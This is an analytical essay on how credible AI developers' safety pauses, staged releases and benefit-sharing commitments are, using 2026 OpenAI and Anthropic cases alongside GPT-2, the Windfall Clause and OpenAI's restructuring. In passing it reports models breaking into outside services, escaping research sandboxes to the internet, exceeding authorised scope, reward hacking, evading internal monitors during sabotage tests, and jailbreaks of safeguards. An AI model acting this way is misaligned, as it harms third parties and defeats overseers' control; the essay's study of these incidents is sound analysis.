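OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, of the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

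OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The disruption was also limited. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and the measures applied to research, not to paid products. Outsiders could not confirm even the two weeks, because only OpenAI and its suppliers can observe the computers used for training.

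OpenAI's pause is weak evidence that it is careful, because a careless company would probably have paused too. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI and other leading developers were under increased scrutiny. Another break-in that month could have brought lawsuits and new laws, so even a developer that cared only about money had reason to pause. Suppose we initially put the chance that OpenAI is careful at 50%. If every careful developer and 80% of careless ones would have paused, the pause raises that chance to only 56%.

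The second pause followed the September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during training.

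This pause has somewhat more evidence behind it. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and told the people who maintain the software, who can confirm that part of its account. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A company that wanted only to look cautious could have paused without searching for weaknesses or letting others publish them.

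OpenAI announced the pause in training in September, while critics were paying attention. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so for three weeks the public had reason to think that training was still stopped. A developer that can end a pause without telling anyone can get most of the goodwill from it with very little delay to its work.

The third case is GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision has the most visible cost of the three, since customers could not buy the model. But OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it lost the additional revenue from an improved version, not its whole frontier business.

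A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A bank would not want an agent that moves money without permission, and would want OpenAI to pay for any damage. A developer that cared little about safety could therefore have shelved the same model for commercial reasons. The decision would be stronger evidence of concern for safety if the model's only fault had been that it endangered people who were not customers, for example by helping users design weapons.

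Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where its models practise tasks, for several weeks. It also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. It did not stop all training, and a developer loses less by slowing down while its main competitor does the same. Like OpenAI, it acted at a time when even a careless company would have wanted to seem careful.

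Anthropic's disclosures are probably better evidence than the pause. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, reported that Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the environments it used to train its production models for misconfiguration or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. It also described an independent review with METR. Anthropic had a commercial reason to repair these environments, because they can teach a model to cheat its users. It had less reason to publish the figure, which makes its earlier training look sloppy and which a careless developer might never have collected.

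For all four decisions, a developer's conduct in the months after the public lost interest would be better evidence of its intent than its conduct during the crisis. If all careful developers but only 30% of careless ones would still pay for OpenAI's monitoring a year later, a developer that still paid would have a 77% chance of being careful. Outsiders would need some way to see that it was still paying.

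### What honest developers pay for costly proof

A careful developer has to give something up to be believed, even though it already deserves trust. In the example where trust is worth $4bn, it has to give up about $1.3bn, because a delay costs it only a third as much as it costs the careless developer. If the same delay cost the careful developer $2.5bn and the careless one $3bn, the careful developer would have to give up more than $3.3bn to earn the same trust. The closer the two developers' costs are, the more of the benefit the careful one has to give up.

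Costly proof also favours rich developers. A delay costing $3bn would have little effect on a company of Anthropic's size, but it could bankrupt a start-up. If the public demands expensive gestures, a large careless developer may seem more trustworthy than a small careful one. Yoder finds that honest states also hesitate to make reassuring gestures, because the available ones often leave them more vulnerable, and this makes hostile states harder to identify. Similarly, if careful developers stop pausing for fear that rivals will overtake them, outsiders can no longer treat the lack of a pause as a sign of carelessness.

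Developers can also take costly actions for show. Rosenstock warns that a signal loses its meaning once people reward it regardless of the conduct it used to indicate. In the classic example, a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. If investors and regulators rewarded every announced pause, developers would have a reason to schedule pauses for weeks when they were replacing their chips anyway.

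Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake and keeping any cost low enough for honest senders to bear. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch, because a weak gazelle could not make the leap, while a fit one can with little effort. For Rosenstock, difficulty of faking can make a signal credible just as high cost can, so outsiders do not have to demand that companies waste resources. They can design their demands so that behaving well is a company's best way to meet them.

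A developer could earn trust by letting outsiders attack its safeguards and publish what they find. This would require little extra work from a careful developer, which has already done most of it, but a careless one would have to build real safeguards or fail in public. Developers would still be tempted to prepare only for the attacks they expected, so the outsiders would have to keep changing their methods.

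## Staged release: what the public sees and what it must take on trust

Staged release leaves a more visible record than most other safety measures, because a developer has to tell people when they can use a model. The record usually omits the developer's reasons for moving from one stage to the next.

### The four steps

A developer that releases a model in stages restricts access at first, studies how people use the model and how they could misuse it, and then decides whether to widen access. It may repeat these steps several times.

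| Step | What the public can usually see | What it usually has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | The date, the rough number of users and some of their names | How the developer chose them |
| Study | How long it lasted | The full test results, and any incidents |
| Decision to widen | The announcement | The rule for moving on, and what result would have stopped the release |
| Wider access | The date, the price and what the product refuses to do | Whether the safeguards hold against determined attackers |

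Customers can check release dates by trying to use the product. If a developer promises to keep a model from the public until March but sells it in January, thousands of people will notice, so p (the chance that outsiders find out) is close to 1. But if the developer cuts an eight-week study to one week and still waits the full eight weeks, only its staff will know. The developer therefore has more reason to keep to the dates than to do the work the delay is meant to allow. A claim that monitoring covers most internal use is harder still to check, because outsiders don't even have a date to check.

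### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw access later. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run them in private and remove the safeguards with further training.

An invented example shows how much the ability to withdraw access matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model brings 10 units of benefit. A dangerous one does 50 units of harm if its weights are public, but only 5 if the developer can shut off access when trouble appears. Immediate release then has an average value of 9 − 5 = 4 with public weights, and 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 with access that the developer can withdraw.

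Suppose that a study costs 1 unit and catches four out of five dangerous models. With public weights, the study raises the value of the release to 9 − 1 − 1 = 7, so it is well worth doing. With access that the developer can withdraw, the release is worth 9 − 1 − 0.1 = 7.9, which is less than it would be worth without the study. A developer can therefore leave its learning until after release only if it can still reverse its decision. The example assumes that the developer notices trouble quickly. If a single fast attack could do all 50 units of harm before anyone reacted, the study would be worth doing even when access can be withdrawn.

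### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, explained the reasons in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The delay gave OpenAI time to study the smaller versions and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

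Four institutions studied GPT-2 during the delay. Cornell looked at how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well statistical methods could detect its writing. OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse and no sign that these people had the skill to carry out their plans.

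This finding was reassuring about amateurs, but governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of a hidden misuse campaign at 20%, and its monitoring would have caught such a campaign 30% of the time. Finding nothing would have lowered the chance only to about 15%. Even if nobody misused a small model, that is limited evidence about whether people would misuse a larger one that writes better.

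Meanwhile, outsiders made waiting less useful by building comparable models. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 but, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish his version. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already described. By November, delaying the full model would no longer have kept that level of capability from the public.

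Some machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI defended the decision as an experiment. It had said in February that it was not sure the decision was right, but that the field would eventually need norms for publishing powerful models. The charge is hard to settle. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the delay cost it little revenue and is weak evidence of sincerity. But it published its reasoning and a template of its legal agreement with partners, and it eventually released everything. The publicity may itself have done some harm. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk of misuse to the press coverage, though that talk had declined by mid-May.

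### The leak of Stable Diffusion

A developer can lose control of a staged release between stages, as happened in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. Stability AI, the company behind it, gave the weights to researchers in August and planned to publish them later that month, but someone posted a copy on the forum 4chan first. The leak made the weights public only slightly early, since Stability AI published them on 22 August. But if the researchers had found a serious danger after the leak, the company could no longer have kept the weights from the public.

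Each additional copy of a model's weights makes a leak more likely. If 1,000 people hold the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the first group use the model there. OpenAI gave some GPT-2 partners an interface for producing text with the larger versions. Users of such an interface can still misuse the model, but they cannot pass it on.

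### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available, largely because of this ability. Instead, it offered the model to the members of Project Glasswing for cybersecurity only. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said it had given access to over 40 other organisations, which it did not name there.

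The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's warning that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back as a precaution because it did not know what the model would do. Anthropic was responding to a specific danger it had already seen in tests.

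According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had therefore gone beyond its own safety framework, which is to its credit. But as a result, outsiders could not learn from the framework what would end the restriction.

The first stages were not fully public either. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review, and launch partners apparently had the model for some weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deployed" a much more capable model. The policy did not define that term, so readers could disagree about whether giving the model to selected companies already counted.

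### Fable 5 and the government's order

When Anthropic announced the expansion to about 200 organisations on 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it and all other developers it knew of had "yet to develop". A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, describing its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

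The two statements don't quite contradict each other. On 2 June Anthropic was talking about safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but not precise. They were mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged, which included most questions about biology and many harmless ones about security. Anthropic may also have been waiting for final test results. But it had been improving the safeguards for months, and a reader of the June post would not have known that a release was a week away.

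Anthropic published some of its evidence. In over 1,000 hours of testing, a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic did not say how much progress would have delayed the release.

Most of this evidence did not come from the first stage. Project Glasswing had helped defenders use Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic presumably learned a lot about the model's abilities. But vetted companies protecting their own software reveal little about how criminals would attack the safeguards. If one in 10,000 people is malicious, an open release to a million people includes about 100 malicious users, while a stage limited to 200 carefully chosen organisations may include none.

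On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and said that other public models could find the same flaws.

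The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is right, the suspension was probably an overreaction. But it showed that a company can withdraw a model worldwide at very short notice if it has kept the weights to itself.

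The table compares what Anthropic said about later access with what happened.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | It hoped to give all users Mythos-level capabilities eventually, once safeguards were strong enough. | Fable 5 came out nine weeks later, with most hacking and biology requests diverted to the older model. |
| 2 June | It would expand Project Glasswing further, in the US and abroad. | Ten days later the government's order cut off access to Mythos 5. Some US organisations regained it from 26 June, before foreign partners. |
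| 9 June | Security organisations would be able to apply for Mythos 5, and some biologists would get access within weeks. | By mid-November security teams and life scientists could apply for a later version, Mythos 5.2. |
| 9 June | Subscribers would have Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, and again when capacity allowed. | They had it for three days. From 1 to 7 July they could spend up to half their usage limits on it, and after that they needed to buy credits. |

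According to the *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, only vetted organisations could use that version. Anthropic has broadly done what it said it would, although most of its statements gave no date or number and would have been hard to break. A government order that Anthropic opposed prevented it from keeping its more specific promise to subscribers.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said that the model would be available soon. A small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities first, and other defenders would get them later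 through the Daybreak Blue programme.

The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the first stage was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities.

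A few days is very little time for that. Anthropic had found with Mythos that checking, reporting and repairing flaws took longer than finding them. OpenAI also seems to have decided on the wider release before it could learn anything from the first stage. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day the rollout began, already called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The first few days could have exposed a technical fault but were unlikely to change the company's view of the risks. The longer-lasting restriction, on advanced hacking work, probably did more for safety.

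OpenAI's approach also has an advantage for outsiders, because any subscriber could check the promise of access within days by looking for the model in the app. A promise to widen access only when it is safe gives the study more influence over the decision, but outsiders cannot tell when the developer has met that condition. A developer could combine the two by announcing an earliest date and the findings that would postpone it.

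### Four explanations of a slow release

A developer may release a model slowly because it is cautious, is short of computing capacity, wants publicity or is under pressure from a government. Several of these reasons can apply to the same release, so outsiders need separate evidence about each stage.

A shortage of computing power cannot explain why Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone but Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. The two are the same underlying model at the same price, so their users presumably need about the same computing power for similar work. A shortage is also a poor explanation for limiting Glasswing partners to defensive work, since a company that was only short of capacity could have raised its prices or put customers on a waiting list.

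Capacity may still have played a part in April. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. If the lower price reflects lower running costs, Anthropic could serve about two and a half times as many requests in June with the same computers. Its safeguards had also improved by then, so outsiders cannot tell from the dates alone which change made the general release possible. It would help to know how heavily Anthropic was using its computers in April, and whether access tends to widen when new data centres open or when safety tests finish. Anthropic said openly that capacity was the constraint on access for subscribers.

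Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because even a real danger can bring a company welcome attention. Maintainers of the affected software could confirm the reports they received, which makes Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find serious flaws much stronger than OpenAI's early fears about GPT-2. Anthropic was also still restricting Mythos models in November, seven months after the first headlines, which a company interested only in attention would have had less reason to do. But exclusive access may have a commercial value that outlasts the news. Internal messages about the timing of the announcement would be good evidence of motive, as would sales that the company privately refused.

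Government pressure clearly explains the June suspension, because the government issued an order. It may also explain OpenAI's decision later that month to offer GPT-5.6 first to "a small group of trusted partners". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the government reportedly requested this limit, and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) also says OpenAI was asked for it.

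The original decision on Mythos looks more like Anthropic's own. On 30 June the company said it had worked closely with the government on a new executive order for the past ten weeks. That work would have begun around 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic restricted the model. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had also worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years. The case of Astra is less clear. According to Chatham House, the executive order, signed on 2 June, called for companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning, and had said it would work with government agencies to test the model. Agencies could settle such questions by publishing the date and content of each request after the model is released.

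Caution is the best explanation for the continued limits on Mythos, since Anthropic removed the restriction where it had safeguards and kept it where it had lifted those safeguards. But a developer that feared lawsuits might have done the same without caring about strangers, and the same is true of OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The reason for a slow release affects what outsiders should expect next. A developer short of computing capacity will widen access when it gets more, whatever its safety tests show. One under government pressure may widen access as soon as the pressure stops. One worried about misuse should wait for better safeguards even when it has spare capacity and no government objects. Outsiders would learn most from watching such a developer under those conditions.

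### Criteria published in advance

Outsiders could follow the decision to widen access much more easily if developers published their rule for it beforehand. OpenAI has partly done this. Under its framework, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had published these conditions before it tested Astra, which made them more awkward to ignore, and the results led it to delay parts of the model's development and release.

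The rule for releasing a Critical model is much less definite. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can see the improvement, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model at 80%. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. Publishing that result was honest, but nobody outside the company could say whether such a finding should have delayed the release.

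A developer that chooses its test after seeing the results is also more likely to pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of five reasonable tests, and the results are independent. If the developer has to name its test beforehand, the model passes 20% of the time. If the developer can run all five and then choose which one counts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This can happen without dishonesty, because the developer's staff may sincerely come to believe that the test with the good result was the most realistic.

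For a model that is good at hacking, useful criteria could state that:

- the first stage will last at least eight weeks
- access will not widen until software makers have repaired 90% of the most serious flaws reported to them
- a universal jailbreak found in the last two weeks will restart the tests
- the developer will publish the results and any exceptions on the day it widens access

These numbers are invented, and a real developer would need to justify its own. The second condition could also give slow software companies a veto, so it would need a time limit.

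Anthropic and OpenAI would both have struggled to write such rules a year earlier, when they did not know what their models could do. If the rules name a test, staff may improve the score on it without making the model safer. Publishing exact pass marks in advance could also help attackers, although a developer could deposit the marks with an outside evaluator and publish them after the release. Fixing the criteria before the main safety tests begin would be enough, when the developer knows roughly what it has built but not how the model will score. The developer could still amend the criteria, but only in public and just before a release.

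### An independent release board

Criteria can determine when access widens, but someone still has to choose who gets it first. In 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board to consider outside researchers' requests to use large models. A board that decided all early access would go further and take that choice away from the developer.

A developer that chooses who gets early access to a powerful model has a conflict of interest, which an independent board could address. Early users can repair their software before their competitors do, and may gain commercially in other ways. The launch partners of Project Glasswing included Amazon and Google, which are major investors in Anthropic. They also run systems on which much of the internet depends, so an independent board would probably have picked them too, but outsiders would then have had more reason to believe they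 were picked for security. A board could also give early access to hospitals or small open-source projects that have little to offer a developer as customers.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. When the US allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 in June, Chatham House noted that the approved organisations were all American. The European Union had received an offer of access early that month but lost it within days. A board with members from several countries might have treated American and foreign defenders more equally, though it could not have overruled a US export order. Governments would also want a say in who joined the board, and companies with a financial interest in early access would lobby its members.

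The board would need to see the test results itself, or it would be choosing users based on whatever the developer told it. With that access, it could help expose broken promises as well as make the choice of users fairer. If members could publish their objections or resign in protest, a developer that skipped its study would be more likely to get caught. A board that could only advise in private would add little to p.

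Speed is the most serious practical problem. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A board that took three months to approve the first users would use up a quarter to a half of the defenders' head start. It could avoid most of the delay by approving a list of eligible organisations before a model existed, and by letting the developer cut off a user immediately but add one only with the board's consent. The board would then have to meet urgently only about organisations not on the list.

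## Promises to share the benefits, and the corporate structures meant to secure them

A promise to share the gains from AI is harder to secure than a promise to test a model or delay its release, because it applies only if the developer succeeds. By then, penalties that once worried the developer may no longer deter it. The people it promised to help also have little bargaining power, because the developer may no longer need the trust, donations and light regulation they could offer early on.

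The developer's self-interest also protects benefit-sharing promises less than safety promises. Skipping a safety test risks an accident that would damage the developer's own business, whereas keeping money it promised to give away only makes it richer. A broken benefit-sharing promise is easier to detect, at least if the promise names an amount, because outsiders can see whether the money arrived. In the condition g ≤ pL + m, p is then close to 1. But g may be hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the condition holds only if the penalty and the developer's scruples together are worth at least that much.

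### How English kings became better borrowers

The kings of seventeenth-century England had a similar problem with their lenders. A king could refuse to repay a loan because he had great influence over the courts and could change the rules. Charles II suspended payment on much of the Crown's debt in 1672. Lenders knew this could happen, so they lent cautiously and charged high interest.

North and Weingast (1989) argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, made the Crown's promises believable by giving Parliament the power to refuse. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented many of the people with money to lend. Kings later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament had also removed two kings within fifty years,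 so later monarchs had reason to take the threat of removal seriously.

Government debt rose from about £1m in 1688 to nearly £17m in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 8% by the end of the decade. The Crown could borrow more because it could no longer do as it liked with the money. North and Weingast stressed that a rule has quite different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it.

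Historians dispute how much of this the Revolution caused. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, describes critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the protection of property improved sharply afterwards. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, even called the English Bill of Rights insignificant. Cox defends a revised version of the original argument that credits a different set of constitutional reforms.

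The objection weakens the story about 1688 more than it weakens the general remedy. A borrower is still easier to believe if its creditors can stop it from rewriting the loan. But if the critics are right, a new constitution may mostly record a shift in power that has already happened. Likewise, a company's charter could give a board the right to refuse, but the people the company depends on could still ignore the board.

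### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a legally enforceable contract early on to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. These are profits that no company could earn without a breakthrough in AI that transforms the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, especially people harmed by the technology that produced it.

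The share rises as profits grow relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative schedule works like income tax bands.

| Part of the developer's annual profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A developer with annual profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the last 1%. Those amounts are 0.009% and 0.2% of gross world product, for a total of 0.209%, or about 10.5% of the developer's profits. If gross world product were $100 trillion that year, the developer would earn $2 trillion and donate $209 billion.

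Signing the clause costs a developer little while such profits are unlikely. A developer that sees a one-in-1,000 chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year faces an expected payment of $209m for that year, which it might accept in exchange for goodwill and better recruits. If it waits to sign until the chance is one in four, the expected payment is over $52bn and its shareholders have a strong reason to object. Rivals also find it easier to agree on such a clause before they know who will win.

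A signed clause would still have to work decades later, against a company with a strong incentive to escape it. If the developer moved half of its $2 trillion in profits to an affiliate that had not signed, its own profits would fall to 1% of gross world product and it would owe only $9bn, about 96% less. The contract would therefore have to count the profits of the whole corporate group and bind anyone who bought the developer's models. Even then, a developer that spent all its revenue on new data centres would report no profits and owe nothing, although its owners would get richer as the shares rose.

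Someone also has to be able to sue, and a charity named in the contract is the obvious choice. But whoever can enforce a contract can usually agree to change it. Suppose the charity is owed $209bn and thinks it has a 30% chance of winning in court. Its claim is worth about $63bn before legal costs and years of delay, so it might settle for $50bn, less than a quarter of the amount promised. A charity that relied on the developer for its yearly budget, or shared directors with it, might accept much less. The developer could make renegotiation harder by signing with several unrelated charities, each of which would have to consent to any change.

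The company could also give the beneficiaries shares at the start, before it becomes valuable. They would then share in its growth, including any growth it never reported as profit, and would not have to ask for payment later.

### OpenAI's Charter and the profit cap

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, which that person can enforce in court. Humanity cannot sue, and the Charter is a statement of principles rather than a contract. The clause about assisting a rival close to success gives, as a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would judge for itself the rival's chances and whether the rival cared enough about safety.

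OpenAI made a more definite promise in March 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit was to receive anything above the cap. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. This is probably the closest any large developer has come to a Windfall Clause, and it had the advantage that investors accepted the cap before they invested.

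OpenAI created the for-profit arm because it could not raise enough money from donors. It says it received about $130m in donations, although its founders had announced $1bn in pledges in 2015. A nonprofit that refused investors might have kept its promises to share the benefits but had none to share. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Amodei making a related argument, that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

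This is a good reason to take investors' money, but it does not show that OpenAI later had to remove the cap. Investors, including Microsoft, had put in billions of dollars with the cap in place. By 2025 OpenAI needed far more, and investors who could buy shares with uncapped returns in other AI companies had less reason to accept a cap. A higher cap might have been enough. Only OpenAI and its investors know what terms would have been acceptable.

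### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025 a group of charities and labour leaders asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene as well. After both attorneys general pressed the company, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta that May, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

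In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and ended the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130bn, a thousand times what donors had given. It also got the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The foundation's 26% stake is worth more to it than the cap would have been if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much less if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case the promise was about. Suppose, to simplify, that investors and staff could have taken at most $1 trillion under the cap and the nonprofit would have received the rest. If the company is worth $1.2 trillion, the foundation gets $200bn under the cap and $312bn from the shares. The two are equal at about $1.35 trillion. If the company is worth $10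 trillion, the foundation gets $9 trillion under the cap but only $2.6 trillion from the shares. The foundation's right to extra shares would narrow that gap, and new share issues could widen it.

But the shares are easier to rely on than a future payment, because the foundation already owns them. It can sell some to fund hospitals or research without waiting for the company to distribute profits.

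The attorneys general agreed not to object to the new structure in return for several commitments. The foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

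That last rule does not cover sharing the benefits. If the directors have to choose between cheap access for poor countries and higher profits, and safety is not at issue, they may weigh the shareholders' interests as usual. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI accepted some duties that bear more directly on sharing. It must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. It must also give the foundation, without charge, any research, models and staff time the foundation reasonably needs for its work. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

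OpenAI also has to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". This gives the Charter's old promises some basis in a signed document, including the promise to assist a rival, which OpenAI left out of its 2026 principles. But a court might enforce only the duty to publish these promises, which is much weaker than a duty to keep them.

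California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone, so OpenAI has given an outsider real power to refuse to end it. That power is limited because the foundation's board may choose to give up the special shares through which it controls the company. The board must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. The agreement does not let him veto the change, but he would have time to go to court.

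The foundation is also close to the company it supervises. At first, only one foundation director, the chair of the safety committee, had to stay off the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to add a second. The other directors can serve on both boards. They must take annual training on their duties to the mission, partly from the company's own compliance officer.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of and donor to OpenAI, sued in 2024, arguing that the company had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit. He asked the court to remove Sam Altman and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions and that he had once proposed a for-profit structure under his own control. They also said the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

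In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the full change only in 2023. He said he would appeal.

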